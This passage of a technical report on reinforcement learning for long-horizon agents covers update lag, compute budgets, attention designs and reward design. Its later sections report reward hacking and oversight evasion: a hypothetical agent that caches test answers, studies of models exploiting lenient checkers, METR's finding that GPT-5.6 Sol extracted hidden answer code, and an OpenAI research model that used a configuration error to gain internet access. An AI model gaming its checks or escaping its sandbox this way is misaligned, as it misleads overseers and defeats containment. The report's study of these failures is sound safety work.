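Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, while SAO stayed stable for about 1,000. Plain GRPO's scores are from before its collapse. On both mathematics tests, most of SAO's gain over plain GRPO came from the masking, which can also be used with groups. SAO and GRPO with masking performed similarly for the first 400 updates, then diverged.

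The remaining gain may not come entirely from lower lag, because SAO also trained on a greater variety of tasks per update. Both methods used 128 episodes per update, but these covered 128 tasks with SAO and 16 with GRPO. The gain also depends heavily on the critic. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each task, the AIME score was 79.8%, below the starting score.

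In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced SAO without its pretrained critic, which is not publicly available. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, once with plain text and once with a Python tool. With the tool, their version was 6.0 points behind GRPO after 100 updates and 1.4 points ahead after 500. Without the tool, it was still 1.7 points behind at the end. At first, their critic's predictions were much worse than predicting the average return, and they took longer to recover with the tool.

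Bai and colleagues therefore start by training both the policy and the critic on groups of episodes, then switch to single episodes once the critic's predictions are good enough. This removed the early disadvantage. With very long episodes, the initial phase would again mean waiting for the slowest episode in each group, though only for part of training. SAO also has to wait for its single episode to end, unless it bootstraps from the critic's prediction.

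### How much lag training can tolerate

The limit of eight updates reflects only General Reasoning's own experience, according to ZenML. Published tests have found both higher and lower limits. In experiments by Piché and colleagues, models trained on alternating schedules with 8 and 16 updates per round learned equally well from a given number of samples. With 32 updates, learning eventually became slower and less stable, and with 64 it diverged. Lag can also do harm before training fails. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports that admitting older data slowed the early learning of an 8-billion-parameter model.

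The number of updates is an incomplete measure of how out of date data is because it leaves out their size. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights on mathematics problems. They varied the number by sending new weights to the generating processors only every 8, 16 or 32 updates, and the size by changing the learning rate, which scales each update. The results were the same for both models.

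| Learning rate | Every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Runs were stable when the product of the interval and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Further runs with the larger model remained stable up to 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. Rewards often rose before a collapse, so rising rewards don't prove that a setting is stable.

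The threshold varies between training setups. Piché and colleagues trained with 32 updates per round at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the product of these two numbers is ten times the value at which the Llama models collapsed. They used a larger model, bigger batches and capped importance weights, whereas Song, Xu and colleagues deliberately used plain GRPO with no further correction for old data.

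Some systems enforce a limit by discarding old data. *INTELLECT-3* drops episodes that span more than a set number of model versions. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that such filters can favour short responses. At QwenGyre's pace, a limit of eight updates would discard every episode longer than 12.6 hours. If the hardest tasks take the longest, the model would learn only from tasks it can finish quickly.

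Lowering the learning rate avoids this selection but slows learning. If weights are updated mid-episode, the tokens of a 56-hour episode would have lags of up to about 35 updates, roughly comparable to an interval of 36 updates. The highest stable product for the Llama models would then allow a learning rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, a fourteenth of the rate that Wang and colleagues use. This extrapolates from small models and short answers, but if the relationship holds, it limits how far the weights can move during one episode. More frequent updates would not speed up learning, because each would have to be proportionally smaller.

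## The compute cost of one update

Out-of-date data limits how far the weights can move while a long episode runs, so each update has to be worth the compute it uses. An update requires generating tokens, reading context, storing attention caches, training on the selected paths, and running tools and sandboxes. Some of this work grows in proportion to the episode's length, and some grows much faster unless the harness keeps the context small.

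### Arithmetic, time and memory

A forward pass takes one token through the model once and needs about two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses on that token. Training on a token needs about three times as many operations, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to calculate the gradient.

The arithmetic below is for the 200-turn episode that reads bank statements. It assumes that the server caches all earlier context, and it leaves out attention.

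| Part | Tokens | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reading instructions and tool outputs | 310,000 | 310,000 |
| Training on the whole record | 410,000 | 1.23 million |

Training accounts for 75% of the total. Masking the tool outputs does not reduce the training compute, because the program still has to process them as context for the tokens it trains on. In branching episodes, it may also process shared context several times. The ten paths in one of Wang and colleagues' episodes contain 1,716 messages in total, but only 1,347 distinct ones.

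Generation nevertheless tends to take longer than training, because the model must produce tokens one after another, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on mathematics with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. Each round took 248.5 seconds, including 170 for generation and 70 for the gradient calculation. In the repository-building runs with the smaller Qwen model, all the training fitted into the time that generation took, with about 21% to spare.

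Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20% of a processor's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining. Under these assumptions, the same arithmetic costs roughly twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

Without the cache, the model would read 41.8 million tokens in the bank-statement episode instead of 310,000, or 135 times as many. The cache may be lost if a server deletes it to make room for other episodes while a tool runs, or if the episode moves to another server. When QwenGyre switches processors from generation to training, it can copy the caches of unfinished episodes directly into the memory of the processors that take over those episodes.

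The cache also takes up memory, and its size per token varies widely between models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token for the part that grows with the context, about 1/437 of the size in DeepSeek's first model. For a million tokens, that part takes 0.9 gigabytes, while the first model would need 389 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of about five Nvidia H100 processors. Larger caches leave room for fewer simultaneous episodes, so each processor produces fewer tokens per second.

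Tools usually need different hardware from the model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that most training environments run on servers without graphics processors. With the smaller Qwen model, each update uses 512 episodes averaging 1.93 hours, or about 990 sandbox-hours, which would cost $99 at an assumed 10 cents an hour. The model's processors cost between $520 and $1,030 per update, assuming eight per server and Epoch AI's price range of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour. Sandboxes would cost much more if a task needed licensed software or laboratory equipment. Scoring can also add to the cost. For example, Wang and colleagues used a separate large model to evaluate the finished repositories.

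The next table shows how each part grows as an episode gets longer, if the number of tokens per turn stays the same.

| Part | Windows of fixed size | One growing window |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the weights, with a cache | In proportion to length | In proportion to length |
| Full attention, with a cache | In proportion to length | With the square of length |
| Reading the context again at every call, without a cache | In proportion to length | With the square, and for attention with the cube |
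| Cache memory per episode | Constant | In proportion to length |
| Training on all paths | In proportion to length | With the square, once attention dominates |
| Sandboxes | In proportion to hours | In proportion to hours |

Limiting the number of paths changes the training row. With QwenGyre's limit of five and fixed-size windows, training compute stops growing once an episode has more than five paths, but the update then leaves out most of the episode.

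### The QwenGyre budget

Each update of Wang and colleagues' larger model uses 512 episodes. At 700,000 tokens per episode, that is 358 million tokens per update and 17.2 billion over the run's 48 updates. The run took 75.42 hours on 192 servers, or about 14,500 server-hours, which is 302 per update.

If each server has eight processors, a common arrangement, the whole run took about 116,000 processor-hours. At Epoch AI's prices, the run would cost between $174,000 and $348,000, or roughly $3,600 to $7,200 per update. These amounts leave out the sandboxes, the evaluator, failed runs and staff.

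Extending the same batch to longer episodes gives the following figures. The last two rows are arithmetic, not reports of actual runs.

| Tokens per episode | Tokens per update | Server-hours per update | Tokens in 48 updates | Cost of 48 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 358 million | 302 | 17.2 billion | $0.17–0.35 million |
| 10 million (extrapolation) | 5.1 billion | 4,300 | 246 billion | $2.5–5 million |
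| 100 million (extrapolation) | 51 billion | 43,000 | 2.5 trillion | $25–50 million |

The extrapolation assumes that cost grows in proportion to tokens, which requires windows of fixed size. It is too high if the five-path limit remains, because the training part of the cost would then stop growing. It is too low if longer episodes finish at more uneven times and leave more processors idle.

The model generates only some of the tokens in the table. If the share were the same as in the bank-statement example, the model would write about 87 million of the 358 million tokens in an update, and the rest would be instructions, files and tool outputs. Training would cover only the generated tokens on the selected paths. If the reported 700,000 tokens include repeated context, the numbers of distinct and generated tokens are even smaller.

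A large developer can afford even the compute in the last row. Time is a tighter constraint, since generating 100 million tokens in sequence can take weeks.

### Estimates of total spending

Developers publish few figures on how much they spend on reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites 100,000 processor-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining computation. At Epoch AI's prices, those hours would cost $150,000 to $300,000. The paper also reports that reinforcement-learning computation grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

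In June 2025, Patel and AJ still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that laboratories were focusing on increasing it and that this had produced major gains in capability. Neither statement gives a total for a current model.

Going by the DeepSeek figures, pretraining took about 2.7 million processor-hours. On the assumptions above, 48 updates with 10-million-token episodes would take 1.7 million processor-hours, or 62% as many. With 100-million-token episodes, they would take about six times as many processor-hours as pretraining. The processors and models differ, so these are only comparisons of scale. They suggest that episodes this long would turn reinforcement learning from a small addition to pretraining into a computation of similar or greater size.

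### One large window or ten small ones

With full attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier token in its window, so a window of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer. A window of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Splitting those tokens into ten windows of 100,000 reduces the total to about 50 billion, or 5 billion per window. Splitting an episode of 100 million tokens into a thousand windows of 100,000 would reduce the comparisons by a factor of a thousand.

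The total saving is smaller because the arithmetic for the weights stays the same. Suppose that comparing a token with 100,000 earlier ones takes as much arithmetic as the rest of its forward pass, and call that amount one unit. In a window of 100,000 tokens, the average token has 50,000 before it and takes 1.5 units, one for the weights and half a unit for attention. In a window of a million, it takes 6 units. Using ten small windows instead of one large one therefore reduces the arithmetic by a factor of four, before counting the summaries that the model has to write and read.

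Aghajohari and colleagues tested very small windows in a method called Delethink. The model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the program deletes everything except the question, about 100 tokens from the start of the first chunk, and the last 4,000 tokens. The model can then write another 4,000 tokens before the next deletion. The model writes no separate summary, so it must learn to put whatever it will need later near the end of the chunk.

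The first chunk and four continuations give 24,000 tokens of reasoning. On competition mathematics, a model of 1.5 billion weights trained with this limit was at least as accurate as one trained the ordinary way. Generation became faster, but the gradient calculation took ten seconds longer, so the time per round fell only modestly, from 248.5 seconds to 215. Most of the 4,000 carried-over tokens go through the model twice. Below about 32,000 tokens, this extra work can outweigh what the method saves on attention.

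Delethink's advantage grows with answer length. Aghajohari and colleagues timed single rounds at different average lengths and used the timings to estimate how long full training runs would take. At about 95,000 tokens per answer, ordinary training would take 27 months on one H100 and Delethink seven. At a million tokens, they calculated a 17-fold reduction in arithmetic. They trained with a limit of 96,000 tokens for only 150 rounds, and the resulting model's answers averaged 36,000 to 42,000 tokens on two sets of competition problems. The million-token figure is therefore only an estimate of compute and is no evidence that a model would learn at that length.

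A coding agent would probably need more than the last 4,000 tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues looked for a task that would defeat their method, Delethink, and chose crossword puzzles, where the model must remember the words it has already found. Larger models that had not been trained with Delethink remained competitive, but the puzzles showed the limits of the small memory. A written summary is therefore probably a better way to keep a coding agent's window small.

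### Sparse attention

Changes to the model itself can greatly reduce the compute and memory needed for a large context window. In some layers, the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, then selects a limited number of the merged entries for each new token. In other layers, it merges many more tokens into each entry and attends to all the merged entries. It also keeps a small number of recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it uses more weights for each token.

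*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* goes further by sharing cache entries between layers and storing them as four-bit numbers. Increasing its context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per generated token by only about a quarter, counting low-precision operations as fractions of an ordinary one. If the increase is spread evenly over that range, a token in a full million-token window takes on average about 11% more compute than one in a full 100,000-token window, compared with four times as much in the full-attention example above.

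For a model of this kind, compaction saves little arithmetic during generation. It is still needed when an episode exceeds the maximum window, and it reduces the cache that the server has to store and move. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* identifies reading new input, cache storage and data transfer as the main remaining costs of running agents. To reduce the computation spent on reading, the model uses 8 billion weights per token when reading and 16 billion when generating, which suits agents because they read far more than they write.

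Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state, so the compute per token does not depend on context length. Aghajohari and colleagues noted in October 2025 that the leading models still contained at least some full-attention layers. Such hybrids keep the quadratic part of the compute, but fewer layers contribute to it.

None of these designs reduces the number of tokens the model must generate in sequence. The model must also still do the basic computation with its weights for every token, so an episode of 100 million tokens requires at least 100 times as much compute as one of 1 million.

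### One long episode or many short ones

The 358 million tokens in one QwenGyre update could pay for very different batches.

| Tokens per episode | Number of episodes | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35,840 | 2,240 |
| 700,000 | 512 | 32 |
| 10 million | 36 | 2 |
| 100 million | 3 or 4 | Less than a quarter of one |

Short episodes give 70 times as many final rewards per token as 700,000-token episodes. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information. Short episodes also finish in minutes, so the model can go through many updates in the time one long episode takes.

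Khatri and colleagues offer some evidence for the other side. In more than 400,000 processor-hours of experiments, mostly on mathematics with a model of 8 billion weights, they found that this curve describes progress well:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the success rate after training with an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Raising the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so the longer episodes eventually gave better results.

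The better choice can depend on the budget, as an example with invented numbers shows. Both kinds of training start at 30%. Short episodes have A = 60%, C_mid = 1 and B = 2, and long episodes have A = 70%, C_mid = 3 and B = 1.5.

| Computation spent | Short episodes | Long episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 36% |
| 5 | 59% | 57% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% |

At 10 units, the short episodes have almost reached their ceiling, and doubling the budget would add only about 0.2 points. Long episodes are then the better use of more compute, even though each one requires a lot of it.

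Training on long episodes could plausibly raise the model's performance ceiling when long tasks require something that short ones never do. In the double-charge repair, the model may discover in turn 250 that its diagnosis in turn 40 was wrong, and then have to decide how much of its work to keep. Thousands of ten-turn repairs would give it no practice at this. Long episodes are also worth considering when the model already solves nearly all the available short tasks and so learns little from them.

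Developers can also use the computation to run the finished model for longer. Epoch AI argues that this is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning if the model can already solve the task with enough computation. Training is more valuable for tasks the model could not solve however long it ran. Epoch AI adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the efficiency of this training has probably improved considerably since o1 and o3.

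If a developer with a fixed budget makes episodes longer by running fewer per batch, the smaller batches could cancel the gains from the longer episodes. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raised the highest performance that training could reach, while on separate tests, models trained with small batches stopped improving early. With a fixed number of episodes per batch, it made little difference whether each task had 8 or 32 of them.

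The comparison ends at 32,000 tokens and involves no tools, so it can't show whether the ceiling keeps rising up to a million tokens. A direct test would train one model on long episodes and another on short ones, with equal computation, until both curves flatten. At QwenGyre's scale, the long-episode run would take well over 100,000 processor-hours if its curve were still rising after 48 updates.

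## Rewards and environments for tasks that take hours or days

Failing to measure the reward wastes much more computation when an episode takes hours than when an answer takes a minute. The training program therefore needs a usable reward even if the model runs out of time or a server crashes. The reward must also be hard to earn without doing the work, because a longer episode gives the model more opportunities to find a shortcut.

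### Partial scores for unfinished work

A pass/fail reward can give a model no credit for completing much of a large task. Wang and colleagues tested their repository-building models on *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where each task is to recreate a real Python library of 300 to 120,000 lines. The benchmark then runs the library's own tests on the result. *CodeTeam* (2026), a system in which several agents divide up the work, passed 48.24% of these tests on average, but none of its 520 runs passed them all, so a pass/fail reward would have been zero for every run.

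Wang and colleagues score whatever work exists when an episode ends, even if it timed out. The evaluator applies the task's scoring rule to the saved files. The length of the episode and the reason it ended do not affect the score.

Suppose a repository has 200 tests, and 120 of them pass when time runs out. The reward is 0.6 under partial scoring and 0 under an all-or-nothing rule. Now suppose none of the 16 episodes in the group passes every test. Four pass 60% of the tests, eight pass 50% and four pass 40%. All-or-nothing rewards would give every episode an advantage of zero. With partial scoring, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the best four episodes get an advantage of +1.41 and the worst four get −1.41.

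The share of tests passed is only a rough measure of progress. The 80 failing tests may depend on a component that would take another day to write, or on one misspelt name. If time runs out while the model is reorganising the code, a single broken import could reduce the score from 0.6 to almost zero. This gives the model a reason to keep a working version throughout, as a careful programmer would. Partial credit also makes the last test worth no more than the first, although a program that is 95% complete may be of little use. A bonus for passing every test would correct this, but only in groups where at least one episode earns it.

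A model's own tests are a poor basis for the reward. In one episode that Wang and colleagues describe, the model's test run reported 259 passes and one skipped test, even though several required packages were missing. So during training, a separate model, Qwen 3.7-Max, scores the repositories with independently written tests. Over 48 updates, the larger model's score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. The benchmark has its own tests, so the gain is evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy the evaluator used in training.

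### Zero scores and missing scores

Wang and colleagues record evaluator crashes separately from scores of zero. A zero means the evaluator checked the work and found nothing that deserved credit, whereas a crash leaves the quality of the work unknown. After a crash, the system can rerun the evaluator on the same saved files until the episode's overall time budget runs out. If it still has no valid score, it excludes the episode from training.

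The table shows what would happen in the example if the evaluator crashed on one of the four best episodes and the program recorded a zero.

| Tests passed | Advantage with correct scores | Advantage with one false zero |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, scored correctly | +1.41 | +1.01 |
| 60%, recorded as zero | – | −3.39 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.28 |
| 40% | −1.41 | −0.46 |

The update would push hard against some of the best work in the group and would weaken the penalty for the worst.

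Wang and colleagues make an exception to their rule that a missing score is not a zero. When an episode fails completely, for example because the sandbox's software fails to download, they insert an empty episode with a reward of zero. The empty episode contains no tokens to penalise, but if its reward counts towards the group average, it distorts the other episodes' advantages just as a false zero does. This would matter more if such failures, which are rare, became common.

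In the smaller model's runs, 6.25% of episodes reached the harness's time limit but still received a score and entered training. The system discarded another 0.87% because they used up the overall budget without a valid score. If these losses were independent, about 13% of groups of 16 would lack at least one score. At the same hourly loss rate, 22% of 56-hour episodes of 10 million tokens would be lost, and 98% of groups would lack at least one score. Training at that length would need spare episodes, or a reliable way to save an episode and resume it after a failure.

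Discarding episodes can also bias the data. The larger model's slowest episodes often reached the overall limit, and if the system discarded those too, the longest attempts were the most likely to be missing from training.

### Tasks that a model can repeat

An accurate score is of limited use if a model can attempt the task only once. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always starts from the same state. He thinks repetition matters so much because models need far more examples than people do. He also thinks this requirement helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using websites and apps than at coding, even though a program can easily check, for example, whether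 an order went through. He mentions other causes too, such as a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

Coding meets both conditions. Developers can put a repository with a missing feature into a thousand identical containers, let an agent work in each, and run the same tests on every result.

A web purchase is easy to check but hard to repeat. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Patel and AJ reported in June 2025 that captchas and other anti-bot measures interrupted this kind of training unpredictably. Prices and stock also change, so two attempts an hour apart may not be the same task.

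Laboratory experiments can be even harder. Suppose a model has two weeks to increase how much enzyme a cell culture produces. An instrument can measure the result, but each attempt needs its own cultures and equipment, and nobody can return a culture to its state on day six to try a different choice. Identical experiments also give varying results. If the yield has a standard deviation of 10% between runs and a better choice adds 5%, it takes about 32 experiments with each choice for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about building a business or winning an election, where the result may take years and nobody can replay the events to see which action worked.

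SAO needs only one episode per task, so it could learn from a stream of different purchases without identical copies. But its critic needs many similar attempts to become accurate, which an expensive experiment does not provide.

The best reply to Dwarkesh Patel's argument is that developers can build simulators. Epoch AI describes training environments that imitate Airbnb, the Bloomberg financial terminal and Excel. In the Airbnb clone, an agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a program checks its answer. Patel accepts that this approach may soon solve computer use. He says building clones currently takes too much manual work, but that models could take over once they are good enough at coding.

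In mid-2026, models could not yet reliably complete large software projects. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 such projects, five of which were clones of products such as Slack and Excel. The best combination of model and harness succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts across all the projects.

Simulators suit online shops because a shop's rules are already software. A simulated cell culture can include only the biology that its designers know, while the purpose of a real experiment is often to discover something they don't. An agent can also learn to exploit errors in a simulator. Patel and AJ describe one that was meant to learn to walk in a physics simulation but found a glitch that let it move sideways without taking steps. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to score robots, cites an argument that unreliable scoring limits reinforcement learning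 in simulated worlds more than exploration does. It also warns that a scoring method's measured accuracy no longer holds once a policy trains against it, because the policy starts to behave in ways the researchers didn't test.

### Why longer episodes make gaming harder to detect

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended work. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he feared this over-optimisation. The final reward also reinforces intermediate steps that only helped to get past the tests, and these are hard to find in a long episode.

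Suppose the model repairing the double charges saves the inputs and outputs of a test run in turn 60. In turn 140 it adds a cache, supposedly for speed, and in turn 220 it makes the program check the cache before calculating anything. Each edit has a plausible purpose, but together they make the program return stored answers to the tests while it still charges real customers twice. A reviewer checking every pair of turns for this kind of combination would have 45 pairs to check in a ten-turn episode and 44,850 in a 300-turn episode.

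A longer episode also gives the model more chances to find a loophole. If the chance is 0.1% per turn, it is 1% over ten turns and 26% over 300. Loopholes affect training most when the task is too hard to solve honestly. If the only episode in a group that passes does so by gaming the tests, no honest success is rewarded alongside it. Desai and colleagues cite SpecBench, a test of coding agents in which the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests widens as the amount of code grows.

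### Gaming during training

The average reward can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct and another 10% are wrong but pass the check, so the average reward is 0.5. After training, 35% are correct and 35% are wrong but pass. The average reward has risen to 0.7, although the model solves fewer problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses mathematically when this happens and demonstrates it in simple simulated decision problems.

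Researchers can rarely observe directly how training exploits a checker's errors, because they don't know the true score of each training episode. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using rules that software applies to permit or refuse requests, for which a program can determine the right answer exactly. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on rewards from deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker also scored every attempt. With one lenient checker, the true reward was lower than under training with exact rewards in every run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. The model exploited a second lenient checker, built differently, even more. This is good evidence that models learn to exploit a checker's errors during training, but the experiment didn't measure how the problem grows with episode length.

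Exploitable checkers are common in the kind of task that agents train on. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks in which researchers asked three leading models to look for exploits. The models found them in 22% of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Because the models were told to look, this figure measures how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often a model would cheat unprompted.

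Desai and colleagues look for such weaknesses before they accept a task. They have an agent try to pass without doing the intended work, and they fix any exploit it finds. In most tasks, the model can see some tests while it works, but stricter hidden tests determine the score. Hiding all the tests would require much more detailed instructions, because the model would lack the feedback that programmers normally use. Developers could take the same precautions with training tasks, although a policy that makes thousands of attempts may still find an exploit that the reviewers missed.

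### Gaming in tests of finished models

Evaluations include much longer attempts, but the models' weights do not change during these tests. In SWE-Marathon, attempts averaged 27.2 million processed tokens. Desai and colleagues detected models trying to exploit the environment or the scoring in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. These results show how finished models behave when they have hours and many tools, but not whether long training episodes taught them to exploit tasks this way.

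METR (2026) found that gaming can make a measurement almost meaningless when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

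| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

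Developers must also choose how to score training episodes in which they detect cheating. Full reward would reinforce the cheating. Discarding the episodes would avoid this but provide no signal against cheating, and METR's experience suggests that it could leave little data on the longest tasks. A score of zero discourages the cheating that a monitor detects, but it can also favour cheating that the monitor misses. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

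OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an internal model designed to work for very long periods. During internal evaluation and use, the model sometimes kept looking for ways around a restriction when earlier models would have stopped. Some sequences of actions led to results that OpenAI would not have approved, although each step looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI suspended access, added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, and later restored limited access. Its models also became worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, and training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer.

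### Containment and the September 2026 pause

If a model gets around a restriction during a training episode and then earns a high reward, the update reinforces the breach along with the model's other actions in that episode. Long training runs with live tools therefore need strict limits on what the model can access, and monitoring that can stop an episode. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that raising security standards in its research environments had caused great cost and delay.

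In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on October 1 with tighter security and no internet access, and OpenAI announced this on October 23. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the restart included reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used teams of agents to search for ways out of its sandboxes and fixed the flaws they found.

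Blocking internet access also limits which tasks a model can train on. Tasks that need live websites would have to use recorded pages or cloned sites, which gives developers another reason to build simulators.

### Work that no test can settle

No program can determine whether a business strategy is sound or a research report is useful, so developers often ask another language model to judge such work against a rubric, a list of criteria. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI trained Deep Research partly on tasks with known answers and partly on tasks that a model judged against a rubric.

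The quality of the judge matters a lot. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges with a reference panel on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 76 to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B 92%. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced this reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Million-token episodes may be harder to judge, since checking a long report properly could require repeating much of the research.

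When part of the work is checkable, tests can limit how much a judge's mistakes inflate the score. For some of the product clones in SWE-Marathon, an agent operates the finished program and judges its interface. The final score is the lower of the test score and the agent's score, so a good interface can't make up for failed tests, or the reverse. The same rule could serve as a training reward, although if either score were unfairly low, the other couldn't raise it.

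Lambert thinks the best measure for products such as Deep Research is closer to human preference than to a verifiable reward, since there may be several good answers and people have to choose between them. But human ratings can reward the wrong behaviour too. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's excessive flattery partly to training on user preferences. Ratings would also take a lot of labour. If a person spent half an hour rating each of the 512 episodes in an update, 48 updates would take about 12,300 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. Developers could train a model to imitate a smaller number of human ratings, but the policy could then learn to exploit that model's errors.

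## Training on short episodes to act over long ones

Developers can avoid most of the difficulties of long training episodes by training on short tasks and letting the finished model run for longer. Reinforcement learning then only has to make each kind of step reliable. The prompt and the harness combine these steps into a long task, given a generous time limit. For the double-charge repair, a developer might train the model separately on finding a fault in a log, writing a test that reproduces it and correcting a single function. Each task takes minutes, has its own test and can run in thousands of identical copies. During the repair, the harness prompts the model for a plan, stores its notes and calls it again until all the tests pass.

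### Lambert's reading of Deep Research

In June 2025, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he suspected leading products already worked this way, giving Deep Research as his example. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had trained the system on tasks requiring a browser and Python, using "the same reinforcement learning methods behind OpenAI o1". Lambert inferred that training had made the model more robust at the individual tasks within a long query, and that OpenAI had not trained it on the result of the whole query. On this reading, the model's ability to complete the whole query also depended on prompting and longer running times. He thought the same was probably true of coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

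This is an inference from one paragraph of a launch post. The paragraph doesn't give the length of the training tasks, so some could have been long. Other developers have since reported training on complete episodes of up to about a million tokens, so a product that works for hours may have learned from long episodes.

Training on short episodes can replace training on long ones only if the skills learned on short tasks still work in long tasks, the model detects and corrects its mistakes, and long tasks require nothing essential that short tasks never do.

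### From reliable steps to long tasks

Because errors compound, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that benchmarks of short tasks understate progress. They also tested whether models can carry out a long task without having to plan it. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect in the first turn, but without written reasoning, its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

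Models did much better with reasoning. In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning managed only a few. Probably no one had trained these 2025 models to add up thousands of dictionary entries, so the result supports the idea that general skills extend to much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues consider success in their test necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, which offers many more possible actions.

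In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether training on single steps is enough. They chained school mathematics problems so that each answer becomes a number in the next problem. For example, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times as much, and the $5 still needed to buy it sets the number of pages in a letter. They rewarded only the last answer. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length.

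| Problems in the chain | Expected if errors were independent | Before training | After staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 37.8% (trained on up to three) |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

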